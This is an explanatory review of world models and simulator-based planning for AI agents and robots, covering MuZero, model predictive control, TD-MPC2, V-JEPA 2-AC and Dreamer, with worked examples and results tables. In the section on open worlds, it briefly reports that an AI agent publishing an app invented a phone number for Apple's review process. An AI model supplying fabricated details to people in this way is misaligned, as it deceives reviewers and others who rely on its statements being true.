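# Learned simulators and world models for planning real-world actions

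## Choosing actions by predicting their consequences

A system that plans with a simulator generates several possible actions, predicts what each would lead to, and carries out the one whose predicted result scores best. Control engineers have planned this way since the 1950s (LeCun, 2022), usually with models they wrote by hand. A *world model* instead learns from data to predict how an environment changes in response to actions. Researchers now build world models for games, robots, websites and computer programs. Simulators are appealing because a mistake made in one uses computing time but does no real damage. It is less clear how much more competent a system becomes by using one.

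### A robot and a full glass

Suppose a kitchen robot has to move a full glass of water from a counter to a tray. It could pinch the rim from above, grip the glass round the middle, or slide it to the edge of the counter and take it from underneath.

Those three options come from a source of candidates, which might be a neural network trained on recordings of people handling glasses, a language model, or a random number generator. A simulator then predicts what would follow from each option. A score turns each predicted result into a number, so that a splash counts as less bad than a broken glass. The fourth part is the planner, the search procedure that picks which candidates to simulate, compares their scores, may try variations on the better ones, and sends one to the motors.

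Suppose a glass on the tray scores 10 points, a broken glass −50 and a splash −2. The simulator predicts that the rim pinch will drop the glass one time in ten, which gives an expected score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. It predicts that the middle grip will drop the glass only one time in fifty but cause a splash every time, which gives 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 − 2 = 6.8. For a grip from underneath, it predicts a drop one time in five, which gives 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. The planner picks the middle grip because it has the highest expected score.

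Suppose condensation has made the sides of the glass wet, but the simulator learned only from dry glasses. The middle grip actually drops the wet glass 15% of the time, so its true expected score is −1. A robot with no simulator, which always pinched the rim because most of its training recordings showed that, would have scored 4. The candidates and the scoring were reasonable and the search worked correctly, so the planning robot did worse only because its simulator predicted the wrong drop rate.

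### States, policies and values

The *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as where the glass is, how full it is, whether it is wet, and how fast the arm is moving. A robot's cameras and touch sensors supply *observations*, which usually show only part of the state. An *action* is what the robot does at one step, and a *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation. The *unaided policy* is the policy used on its own, without search in a simulator.

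*Reward* is the score for a single step. *Value* is the total reward to expect from a situation onward. Getting a firm hold on the glass brings no reward, but it leads to a situation with high value because success is likely from there. Later rewards usually count for less. With a *discount* factor of 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full amount. The *horizon* is how many steps ahead a plan looks, and a *rollout* is one simulated sequence of actions and predicted results. When the outcome is uncertain, a planner may run many rollouts of the same candidate plan and average their scores.

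A *Markov decision process* gathers these pieces into one mathematical object:

$$\mathcal{M} = (S, A, p, R, \gamma)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. The function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R(s,a)$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state, so that the earlier history adds nothing. The value of state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is then

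$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} R(s_k, a_k) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

where $\pi$ supplies each action and $p$ each next state. A world model is an estimate of $p$, written $\hat{p}$. The simplest way to plan with one is to look a single step ahead and choose the action with the highest

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{p}(s' \mid s, a)\, V^{\pi}(s').$$

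When the probabilities are known and the problem is small, a planner can calculate the best action directly. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a shop with room for two units of stock, where demand in each period is 0, 1 or 2 units with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Each unit ordered costs 1, and the shop also pays the square of any gap between stock and demand. In the last period, if the shelf is empty, ordering nothing costs 1.5 on average, ordering one unit costs 1.3, and ordering two costs 3.1. Working backwards over three periods gives a complete policy, which is to order one unit when the shelf is empty and nothing otherwise. The shop can find this policy without trial and error on real customers because the model already includes the demand probabilities.

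Real problems rarely come with such a table. Gammelli and colleagues point out that friction and contact are hard to model accurately, and that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten variables with ten possible values each give ten billion states. These difficulties motivate models that learn $p$ from data and searches that examine only a small part of what could happen.

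### World models, engineered simulators, digital twins and sandboxes

The term "world model" is now used loosely. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by World Labs, which builds such systems, observes that people apply the term to a video generator that produces physically impossible flames, a language model improvising a game, and a physics engine. The essay also counts planners as a kind of world model. Separating the predictor from the planner is more useful, because a system can predict well but plan badly, or the reverse.

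A world model differs from a video generator in that its prediction, $p(s' \mid s, a)$, depends on the action $a$. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a world model to predict how the environment changes under intervention, not only how observations vary together. For example, if careful people grip a glass round the middle only when it is dry, that grip will almost never fail in recordings of them. A model that has learned only this pattern will rate the grip as safe on a wet glass too.

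In an engineered simulator, people write down the rules. The computation may look nothing like the thing it predicts. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Craik (1943) gave the example of Kelvin's tide predictor, which used pulleys and levers to add oscillations of different frequencies so that their sum matched the height of the tide. Such a simulator goes wrong where its designers left something out or got a constant wrong, but they can check the equations for such mistakes.

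A digital twin is a model of one particular physical system that is updated as that system changes. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) requires that data from the physical system update the model and that the model's predictions inform decisions about the system. An aircraft engine's twin might take in new data after each flight and help schedule maintenance. A twin may use physical equations, statistical models or both, so the term describes a model's relation to a real object more than a technique. For example, a general kitchen simulator becomes a twin of a particular kitchen once it tracks that kitchen's current state, such as which glasses are wet.

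A sandbox runs real software instead of predicting what it will do. In *OSWorld* (2024), a test environment for AI agents that operate computers, the agent clicks on a point of the screen and the program responds. A planner can try candidate actions in a sandbox and reset it afterwards, with no modelling error about the program itself. The remaining error comes from what the sandbox leaves out. For example, a test copy of an email program will send a message correctly, but it won't show how a colleague would react to it.

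### What an open world adds

In chess the rules list the legal moves, the board shows the whole state, and losing has no consequences beyond the game. The statistician Leonard Savage called situations of roughly this sort small worlds, and thought it "preposterous" to apply his own theory of rational choice outside them. Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, explains the distinction with two proverbs Savage used. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large one you sometimes have to cross a bridge when you come to it. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, adds that a game is a small world almost by definition. *Are Rational Actor Models Rational Outside Small Worlds* contrasts a manufacturer, who can prove that no other design of tin can uses less tin, with the designer of an aircraft's flight control system, who faces operating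 conditions too complex and uncertain for any such proof.

Publishing an app is a milder, well-documented case. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where certain credentials were. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went to writing the app and the rest to checking on the progress of Apple's review.

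Nobody could have listed the available actions in advance. For example, the agent made up a phone number for the review process, an action that a game designer would not think to include. Much of the state was hidden inside Apple, and the agent could only keep asking. The environment also included other people, so a simulator of the task would have had to predict what a reviewer would accept. The task also lacked a full score. Whether the app is published determines whether the agent succeeded, but not how many points to deduct for a false phone number, and Kapoor and colleagues relied on reading the agent's logs instead of a single automatic grade.

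Some actions in an open world also can't be undone, such as giving a patient the wrong dose. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) uses medicine as its test case for this reason. A simulator would be most valuable for planning irreversible actions, but its errors also do the most harm there.

The App Store result also matters because the agent did fairly well working directly on the live platform, so simulated planning has to outperform agents that already have some ability without it. But this was a single success, and as Kapoor and colleagues stress, one good run shows that something is possible without showing how often it would work.

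### Early history

Craik suggested in 1943 that thinking works by simulation. An organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose. He also warned that any such model must break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates. In machine learning, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller coupled to a learned model in 1990. That year, Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* presented Dyna, a program that learned a navigation task by trial and error while also learning a model of the task and using it to plan routes. Sutton's 1991 description, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, already allowed for models that were "ofttimes incorrect". The modern wave dates from *World Models* (2018),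 for which Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 random drives in a car-racing game. They used these to train one network to compress each video frame into 32 numbers and a second to predict the next set of numbers from the current set and the action. A controller with only 867 parameters then learned to steer. It averaged 632 points with the compressed frame alone and 906 when it could also read the internal state of the predicting network, just above the 900 that counted as solving the game. The system did no search, so a world model can improve a policy without planning. Ha and Schmidhuber also trained a controller for the game Doom entirely inside a learned model. The later systems MuZero and Dreamer took planning and simulated practice much further.

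### The argument for acting through a simulator

The argument for expecting such a system to act competently in an open world has five premises. It is a reconstruction that combines claims different authors make separately.

1. A model that only predicts or proposes can supply candidate actions.
2. A simulator can rank those candidates by their consequences.
3. Search then finds better actions than the unaided policy would take.
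4. The ranking survives selection: the candidate that comes top in simulation is also good in reality.
5. The ranking holds in the situations that the plan leads to, as well as in those the simulator learned from.

Therefore the combined system can act competently without trial and error in the world.

A language model can list ways to lift a glass on request, whether or not it has any goals. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an outer program proposes installing a software patch, and a separate predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness. The remaining risk is that the list of proposed actions omits the only good option, since simulating the listed actions will not add it.

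The second premise can hold even if the predictions are inaccurate, as long as they rank the candidate actions correctly. If the kitchen simulator had halved every drop rate, the three grips would have scored 7, 7.4 and 4 instead of 4, 6.8 and −2, and the middle grip would still have ranked first. The harm came from an error that affected only one grip. But the simulator must cover everything that affects the score, which in an open world includes people. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a model with the power to veto harmful actions would have to forecast the social world as well as the physical one.

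The policy improvement theorem, which Gammelli and colleagues set out, supports the third premise. If a new policy chooses in each state the action with the highest value, assuming the old policy takes over afterwards, the theorem guarantees that the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state. But the theorem assumes the true $p$. If $\hat{p}$ is used instead, the guarantee covers only the simulated world.

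The argument therefore depends mainly on the fourth premise. A candidate can score highest because it is good or because the simulator overestimates it, and the planner can't tell which from the score. A wider search finds more candidates of both kinds. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, the conference version of their work, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) added noise to a learned environment to stop the controller from exploiting the environment's imperfections.

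When a simulator predicts several steps ahead, each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction, so the tenth prediction depends on nine earlier guesses. The plan may also lead to situations that the simulator's training recordings don't cover. If a robot grips a glass at an odd angle, it may have to continue from a posture that no recording contains. The simulator's accuracy on ordinary grips is then weak evidence that it will predict the next step correctly.

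Even if all five premises hold, "without trial and error" is true only in a narrow sense. The car-racing model learned from 10,000 drives by a program that steered at random, so the trial and error took place beforehand, in a game where crashes did no harm. A robot maker can also collect data by trial and error, though the robot might break a few hundred glasses. But a hospital cannot give patients random treatments to see what happens, so a model of its patients would have to learn mostly from records of treatments that doctors chose for reasons the records may not contain.

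## Search at decision time in MuZero and model predictive control

The kitchen robot compared three grips by looking one step ahead in a simulator it already had. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns its simulator as it plays and uses it to search many moves ahead. MuZero needs a fixed list of possible actions, such as the moves in chess or the joystick positions of a video game. A robot arm has no such list because it can move by any amount in any direction. Planners for such machines mostly use model predictive control, which plans a short action sequence, executes only the first part and then plans again. Both methods run a new search before each action.

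### MuZero's three networks

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, used the rules of the game during search to determine which moves were legal, what position each move led to, and when the game ended. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced these rules with neural networks that learn from play.

The *representation network* $h$ turns recent observations into an array of numbers called a hidden state. In chess the observations are the last 100 positions, and in an Atari video game they are the last 32 frames together with the actions that led to them. The *dynamics network* $g$ takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The *prediction network* $f$ takes a hidden state and outputs a policy $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$:

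$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The superscript counts simulated steps. Applying $g$ again and again, with a different action each time, produces a rollout.

MuZero is trained to predict only reward, value and policy, not observations, so its hidden state need not resemble the board or contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. A kitchen robot built this way could ignore the pattern on the tray, but it would have to represent whether the glass is wet, because that affects the reward. Researchers call a model *value-equivalent* if planning in it gives the same values as planning in the real environment, whatever else it gets wrong. One drawback is that a person can't look at a predicted hidden state and see what position it represents.

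MuZero still gets the list of legal moves for the current position from the real game. Deeper in the search, it does not check whether moves are legal, and a simulated game can even continue past checkmate. This does little harm in practice because the policy network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in real games.

### One simulation, step by step

MuZero uses its networks inside a Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the current hidden state, and each branch is an action that leads to another hidden state. For each action $a$ at each node $s$, the program stores a visit count $N(s,a)$, an average value $Q(s,a)$ and a prior $P(s,a)$, which is the probability the policy network assigned to that action. It also stores the predicted reward and next state to avoid computing them twice. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per search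 in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation has three stages.

*Selection* starts at the root and follows, at each node, the action with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

The first term favours actions that have led to good results so far. The second favours actions that the policy network rates highly and that the search has rarely tried. The factor $c$ starts at 1.25 and grows slowly, reaching about 1.29 after 800 visits.

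Suppose a board position has two candidate moves, with values running from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The search has tried the first move three times and the second once. Their average values are 0.4 and 0.6, and their priors are 0.7 and 0.3. The four visits have a square root of 2, so the scores are

$$0.4 + 1.25 \times 0.7 \times \tfrac{2}{4} \approx 0.84 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6 + 1.25 \times 0.3 \times \tfrac{2}{2} \approx 0.98.$$

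The search follows the second move, although the policy network prefers the first.

*Expansion* begins when selection reaches an action whose result is not yet in the tree. The dynamics network computes that result, and the prediction network estimates the new node's value and provides priors for its actions. Older versions of Monte Carlo tree search estimated a new node's value by playing random moves from it. MuZero uses the prediction network's estimate instead, so each simulation needs at most one call to the dynamics network.

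*Backup* carries the new value up the path to the root and updates every average along the way. Suppose the new node has a value of 0.2 for the player choosing at the root. The second move's average falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and its visit count rises to 2. The scores are now about 0.89 for the first move and 0.68 for the second, so the next simulation goes back to the first.

In a game that awards points along the way, backup also adds up the predicted rewards. MuZero's discount factor for Atari was 0.997. If two simulated steps bring predicted rewards of 0 and 10, and the last state has a value of 50, the total is $0 + 0.997 \times 10 + 0.997^2 \times 50 \approx 59.7$. Scores vary widely between video games, so before applying the selection rule, the program rescales values to between 0 and 1 using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far.

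When the simulations run out, MuZero chooses an action by its visit count:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how much the choice varies. With three visits to one move and two to the other, a temperature of 1 gives the first move a probability of 60%, and a temperature of 0.25 gives it 84%. Visit counts are a safer guide than average values. A move can have a high average after one lucky simulation, but it will get many visits only if its value stays high as the search goes deeper. This gives some protection against a single overoptimistic prediction, but much less if the model is wrong in the same direction about everything that follows a move.

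### Learning from its own searches

MuZero stores the games it plays, along with the result of every search. In training, it picks a position from a stored game, computes the hidden state, and then applies the dynamics network five times with the actions that the program actually took. At the starting position and after each of the five steps, the training procedure compares predictions with the record:

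$$\ell_t(\theta)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r_t^k)+\ell^v(z_{t+k}, v_t^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, \mathbf{p}_t^k)\Big]+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $K$ is 5 and $\theta$ stands for the weights of all three networks. The first term of the loss compares the predicted reward $r$ with the observed reward $u$. The second compares the predicted value $v$ with a target $z$, which in a board game is the final result. In Atari, $z$ is the discounted sum of the next ten rewards and the search's estimate of the value after them. The third term compares the policy $\mathbf{p}$ with the search's visit proportions $\pi$, and the last discourages large weights.

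Training the policy on the search's visit counts makes the system improve over time. In the example, the network gave the two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but the search split its five visits 3 to 2, so training would push the network towards 0.6 and 0.4. The next search from a similar position then starts with better priors, so it can use its simulations on better moves and produce a better target again.

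MuZero's loss covers several consecutive steps, so the networks learn to predict from hidden states that the dynamics network itself produced, as they must do in a search. A model trained only on single steps, each starting from a real observation, would get no training on states that contain its own small errors.

A variant called MuZero Reanalyze uses computing time to learn more from the same amount of play. It searches stored positions again with its latest networks. The recorded moves and rewards stay the same, but the new search may find a better move than the one played, and its visit counts replace the old policy target. Schrittwieser and colleagues used these fresh targets in 80% of training updates and drew about 20 times as many training samples from each recorded state as in the standard version.

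### The 2019 results and later versions

In 2019 MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, without access to the rules during its search. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested it on 57 Atari games, using a scale on which random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. MuZero's median score was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program, which had no world model. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games.

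MuZero averaged 0 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 4,753 for the human tester. Players of this game have to get through a long series of obstacles before scoring, and a model that learns only about reward, value and policy has very little to learn from until the first points arrive.

MuZero's main Atari result also took 20 billion frames of play, or more than ten years at normal speed. The Reanalyze version used 200 million frames per game, about 39 days, and reached a median score of 731%, against 431% for the best earlier program with that much data. A learned simulator therefore reduced the trial and error but didn't come close to removing it. The experience also doesn't cover every way of playing. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that the model's value predictions got worse for policies less like the ones that had collected its data.

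Several later versions of MuZero removed some of its restrictions. The 2019 dynamics network predicts exactly one next state for each action, which doesn't suit a game with dice. Stochastic MuZero (Antonoglou et al., 2022) splits each step in two. It first predicts the situation after the player's action but before the dice roll, then gives probabilities for the possible chance outcomes. This lets the search average over rolls, as it must in backgammon.

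Hubert and colleagues introduced Sampled MuZero in 2021 for problems with too many possible actions to search, including continuous actions, where the number is infinite. It samples a limited number of actions from the policy and builds the search tree from those alone. It adjusts its calculations for the sampling, but the search can still miss a good action to which the policy assigns a low probability.

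When MuZero runs only a few simulations, its original selection rule may leave most moves untried, which makes the visit counts a poor training target. Gumbel MuZero (Danihelka and colleagues, 2022) samples a set of different candidate moves at the root and eliminates the weaker ones in rounds. According to He and colleagues, it plays Go strongly even with two or four simulations per move.

EfficientZero (Ye et al., 2021) was designed to learn from small amounts of data. It adds a training term that pulls each predicted hidden state towards the encoding of the actual next frame, so it can learn from every frame, including the many without a reward. With about two hours of play per game, EfficientZero exceeded the human tester's score in the median game of a 26-game Atari benchmark. Like MuZero, it doesn't generate future frames, but it partly abandons MuZero's original idea that a model needs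 to predict only reward, value and policy.

### Model predictive control for continuous actions

A typical command to a robot arm consists of seven numbers: three for the hand's change in position, three for its rotation and one for how far the gripper opens. With only ten settings for each number, there are ten million possible commands at every step. A planner can't give each one a branch in a tree, so it samples whole action sequences and improves them.

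In model predictive control, the planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead and picks the best sequence of actions it can find. The robot carries out the first action, observes the result through its cameras, and plans again from there. If a glass it is holding slips by a centimetre, the next plan starts from the glass's actual position rather than its predicted one. An error in predicting the fifth step matters only if it changes which first action the planner chooses. But replanning comes too late if the first action is a mistake the robot can't undo, such as letting go of the glass.

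The *cross-entropy method* is a common way to find the sequence. Suppose a gripper has to move 6 cm to the right, and the planner can only simulate a command and measure how far from the target the gripper would end up.

1. The planner draws random commands from a bell curve centred on zero. Say it gets −6, −3, 1, 4 and 7 cm.
2. The simulator predicts the result of each. The errors are 12, 9, 5, 2 and 1 cm.
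3. The planner keeps the best two commands, 4 and 7.
4. It fits a new, narrower bell curve to them, with a mean of 5.5 cm and a standard deviation of 1.5 cm.
5. It draws five new commands from that curve, say 3.9, 5.1, 5.8, 6.3 and 7.6 cm. The best two are now 5.8 and 6.3, so the next curve has a mean of 6.05 cm.

After a set number of rounds, the planner returns the mean. For a longer plan, it keeps a separate curve for each of the seven numbers at each step and scores each sequence as a whole. The robot then executes only the first step.

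The method needs only a simulator that it can run many times, not a formula for how the score depends on the actions. It can go wrong when there are two good solutions. For example, if some of the best sequences pass an obstacle on the left and others pass it on the right, their average may run straight into it, at least until most of the best sequences in later rounds pass on the same side.

Long plans are hard to find by sampling, even with a perfect simulator. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) considers a task with ten possible actions at each step, only one of which is right. A planner that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding the right one over three steps, but only about a one in ten million chance over ten steps. Real planners do better than random guessing, but they often look only about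 three steps ahead, partly for this reason and partly because prediction errors accumulate.

### Scoring a short plan in TD-MPC2

A plan that looks only three steps ahead will undervalue anything that pays off on the fourth. TD-MPC2, a system that Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, designed for continuous control, handles this by adding a learned value at the end of the plan. Like MuZero, it encodes the observation into a hidden state $z$ and predicts later hidden states without reconstructing what the robot would see. The score of a sequence of $H$ actions is

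$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h} R(z_h,a_h) \;+\; \gamma^{H} Q(z_H,a_H).$$

$R$ is the predicted reward at each step, $Q$ is the predicted value at the end of the plan, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a kitchen robot has two three-step plans. Tidying nearby cutlery earns a reward of 1 at each step and ends in a situation with a predicted value of 2, for a total of about 4.2. Getting a firm hold on the glass earns no reward within three steps but ends in a situation with a predicted value of 9, for a total of about 6.6. The planner therefore chooses the glass, but it would choose the cutlery if it left out the final value.

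The final value accounts for what happens after the plan's last step, but it is another learned quantity that may be wrong. An overestimate in $Q$ can rank a bad plan first even if the system has predicted the three steps correctly. Chang and colleagues found that search can worsen performance in this way even with an accurate model.

TD-MPC2 searches with model predictive path integral control, which resembles the cross-entropy method but gives better sequences more weight when it refits the curves. The search starts from the previous plan, shifted forward by one step, and a learned policy supplies some of the first candidates. During training, the system compares its predicted hidden states with encodings of the observations that followed, and its reward and value predictions with targets from recorded experience.

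Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated tasks, including running, picking up objects and controlling a hand with realistic muscles, using the same settings for all of them. It learned more from the same amount of experience than the earlier methods they compared it with. They also trained a single model with 317 million parameters to do 80 of the tasks, using 545 million recorded transitions from agents that had each learned one task. This model scored an average of about 71 out of 100, compared with 16 for a model with one million parameters.

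### V-JEPA 2 on real robot arms

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of planning to real robots. In this system, from Meta, an encoder learned to represent video from more than a million hours of internet footage. A second network, with about 300 million parameters, then learned how a robot's actions change those representations. The version with this network is called V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". The second network trained on less than 62 hours of video of a Franka robot arm under human remote control. The recordings had no task or success labels, and they included failed attempts.

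The robot receives its task as a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns the photograph into a representation $z_g$, and the planner looks for the actions whose predicted result comes closest to it:

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \big\lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \big\rVert_1$$

Here $z_k$ represents the current camera image, $s_k$ is the position of the robot's hand, and $P$ is the predicted representation after $T$ actions. Lower scores are better. There is no reward and no learned value at the end of the plan.

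In the reported timing test, the planner used the cross-entropy method with ten rounds of 800 samples, so it simulated 8,000 actions for every real one. This took 16 seconds on one graphics card. The plan was only one action long, and each action could move the hand by at most about 13 cm.

Looking one action ahead works for reaching, where every step towards the target makes the camera image look more like the goal. Moving a cup is different because the arm has to go to the cup first. Assran and colleagues therefore divided pick-and-place tasks into stages by supplying two extra images, one of the robot gripping the object and one of the object near its destination. The planner found the movements for each stage, working towards the first image for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final goal for 4. At 16 seconds per action, planning those 18 steps takes nearly five minutes.

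The comparison was with Octo, a policy that imitates recorded demonstrations and acts without a simulator. Its developers had trained it on more than a million robot trajectories, and Assran and colleagues trained it further on the full dataset from which their own 62 hours came. They ran ten trials of each task in each of two laboratories, neither of which appeared in that dataset:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
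|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Planning did much better than imitation on most tasks that involved an object. The figures are less useful for comparing tasks. Pick-and-place succeeded more often than grasping alone, even though it includes a grasp, but the two tasks used different goal images and each average comes from only 20 trials.

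Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a video generator they had adapted to predict the effects of robot actions. Cosmos was slower than V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts compact representations instead of video. Even with a tenth as many samples, Cosmos needed four minutes per action. In the one laboratory where they compared the two, Cosmos never completed pick-and-place, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box.

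The system was sensitive to the camera's position. The robot's base was often out of view, so the model had to infer which way a command would move the hand. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked for all the experiments.

### Longer plans in 2026

Work in 2026 has improved both the representations and the planning. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoder that represents spatial detail better and reports a gain of 20 percentage points in grasping on a real robot. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds a higher level of planning to the V-JEPA 2-AC design, so a person no longer has to supply the intermediate images. Given only a final goal image, the hierarchical planner placed a cup correctly in 70% of trials and a box in 60%, while single-level planners failed.

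The most direct successor is *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), which Meta researchers and their collaborators released in October. The team trained models with up to eight billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot, about a hundred times as much robot data as V-JEPA 2-AC had. On a real arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts. The last figure is hard to compare with V-JEPA 2-AC's higher 80% and 65%, because RoboJEPA received only one image of the final result. Computing a multi-step plan took several seconds on a group of graphics processors.

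π0.5, an imitation policy that took written instructions instead of images, did better at pick-and-place (53%) but succeeded at only 5% of grasps and no lifts. Zholus and colleagues suggest that "lift" was too rare in its training recordings. They do not treat the two systems as directly comparable, because the training and the form of the instructions differed.

They also found that a model has to be trained on long predictions if a planner is going to use them. In one simulated task, the arm had to go round a kitchen appliance to reach its target. When the models were trained only on two-step rollouts, a larger model was often no better than a smaller one. After a final stage of training on ten-step rollouts, performance rose steadily with training compute. With models under 300 million parameters, the arm still tended to get stuck on the wrong side of the appliance.

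A few seconds per plan is too slow if objects are moving. *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reorganised the prediction step so that comparing candidate plans takes less computation. The system averaged 96.5% success on four standard tasks and planned 2.41 times as fast as INTACT, a rival method. It averaged 87.67% on a new set of tests with deadlines, and 73.83% when conditions changed in ways its training had not covered.

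## Dreamer and training in imagined experience

The V-JEPA 2-AC robot waits 16 seconds before each movement while its planner compares simulated actions. Engineers can instead train a policy in the simulator beforehand, until it performs well there, and the robot then acts on that policy without any search. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this *background planning*, and call a search before each action *decision-time planning*. With background planning, the kitchen robot would train on thousands of simulated glasses overnight and reach for the real one in the morning without stopping to plan.

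Researchers call rollouts from a world model *imagined* experience. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller for the game Doom on imagined experience. The best-known systems trained this way are the Dreamer programs, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019.

### The training cycle

Dreamer repeats five steps:

1. Act in the real environment and store the observations, actions and rewards.
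2. Train a world model on the stored experience.
3. Pick states from that experience and roll the model forward from each one, with the current policy choosing the actions.
4. Use these imagined rollouts to train two networks, an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which predicts value.
5. Return to the first step with the improved actor.

The details below are those of the third version, DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in *Nature*. Its world model is *recurrent*, meaning that it carries a memory from one step to the next:

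$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

The memory $h_t$ summarises the past. The encoder $q$ combines it with the current observation $x_t$, such as a camera image, into a compact code $z_t$. The predictor $p$ estimates that code from the memory alone. An imagined rollout has no observations, so it uses the predictor's estimates instead. The memory and the code together form the model's state $s_t$.

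Three more networks read this state. One reconstructs the observation, one predicts the reward, and one predicts whether the episode will continue. (If the kitchen robot breaks the glass, the episode ends and no later reward can follow.) The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ adds up the errors in reconstruction, reward and continuation. The other two terms both measure the gap between the encoder's code and the predictor's prediction of it. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}}$ reduces this gap by improving the predictor, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$ by making the encoder's codes easier to predict. Codes that contained no information would be the easiest to predict, so to discourage them, both terms stop having any effect once the gap falls below about 1.44 bits.

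Dreamer depends on reconstructing observations, which MuZero doesn't do. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, reports experiments that blocked different training signals from shaping the model's internal codes. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal and much less on reward and value. Reconstruction uses some of Dreamer's capacity on details such as the pattern on a tray, but it lets Dreamer learn from every frame, including those before the first reward.

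Each imagined rollout starts from a state the program actually reached and runs for about 15 steps, which limits how far prediction errors can build up. The rollouts take little computation because the model predicts compact codes instead of images. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 trained on each recorded step about 32 times and started new rollouts each time, so it took roughly 480 imagined steps for every real one.

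### What the critic and actor learn

Fifteen steps are too few to show the result of most plans, so the critic, like the final value in TD-MPC2, estimates what comes afterwards. It learns to predict the *λ-return*, which mixes the rewards in the rollout with the critic's own estimates:

$$R_t^{\lambda} = r_t + \gamma c_t\Big[(1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}^{\lambda}\Big], \qquad R_T^{\lambda} = v_T$$

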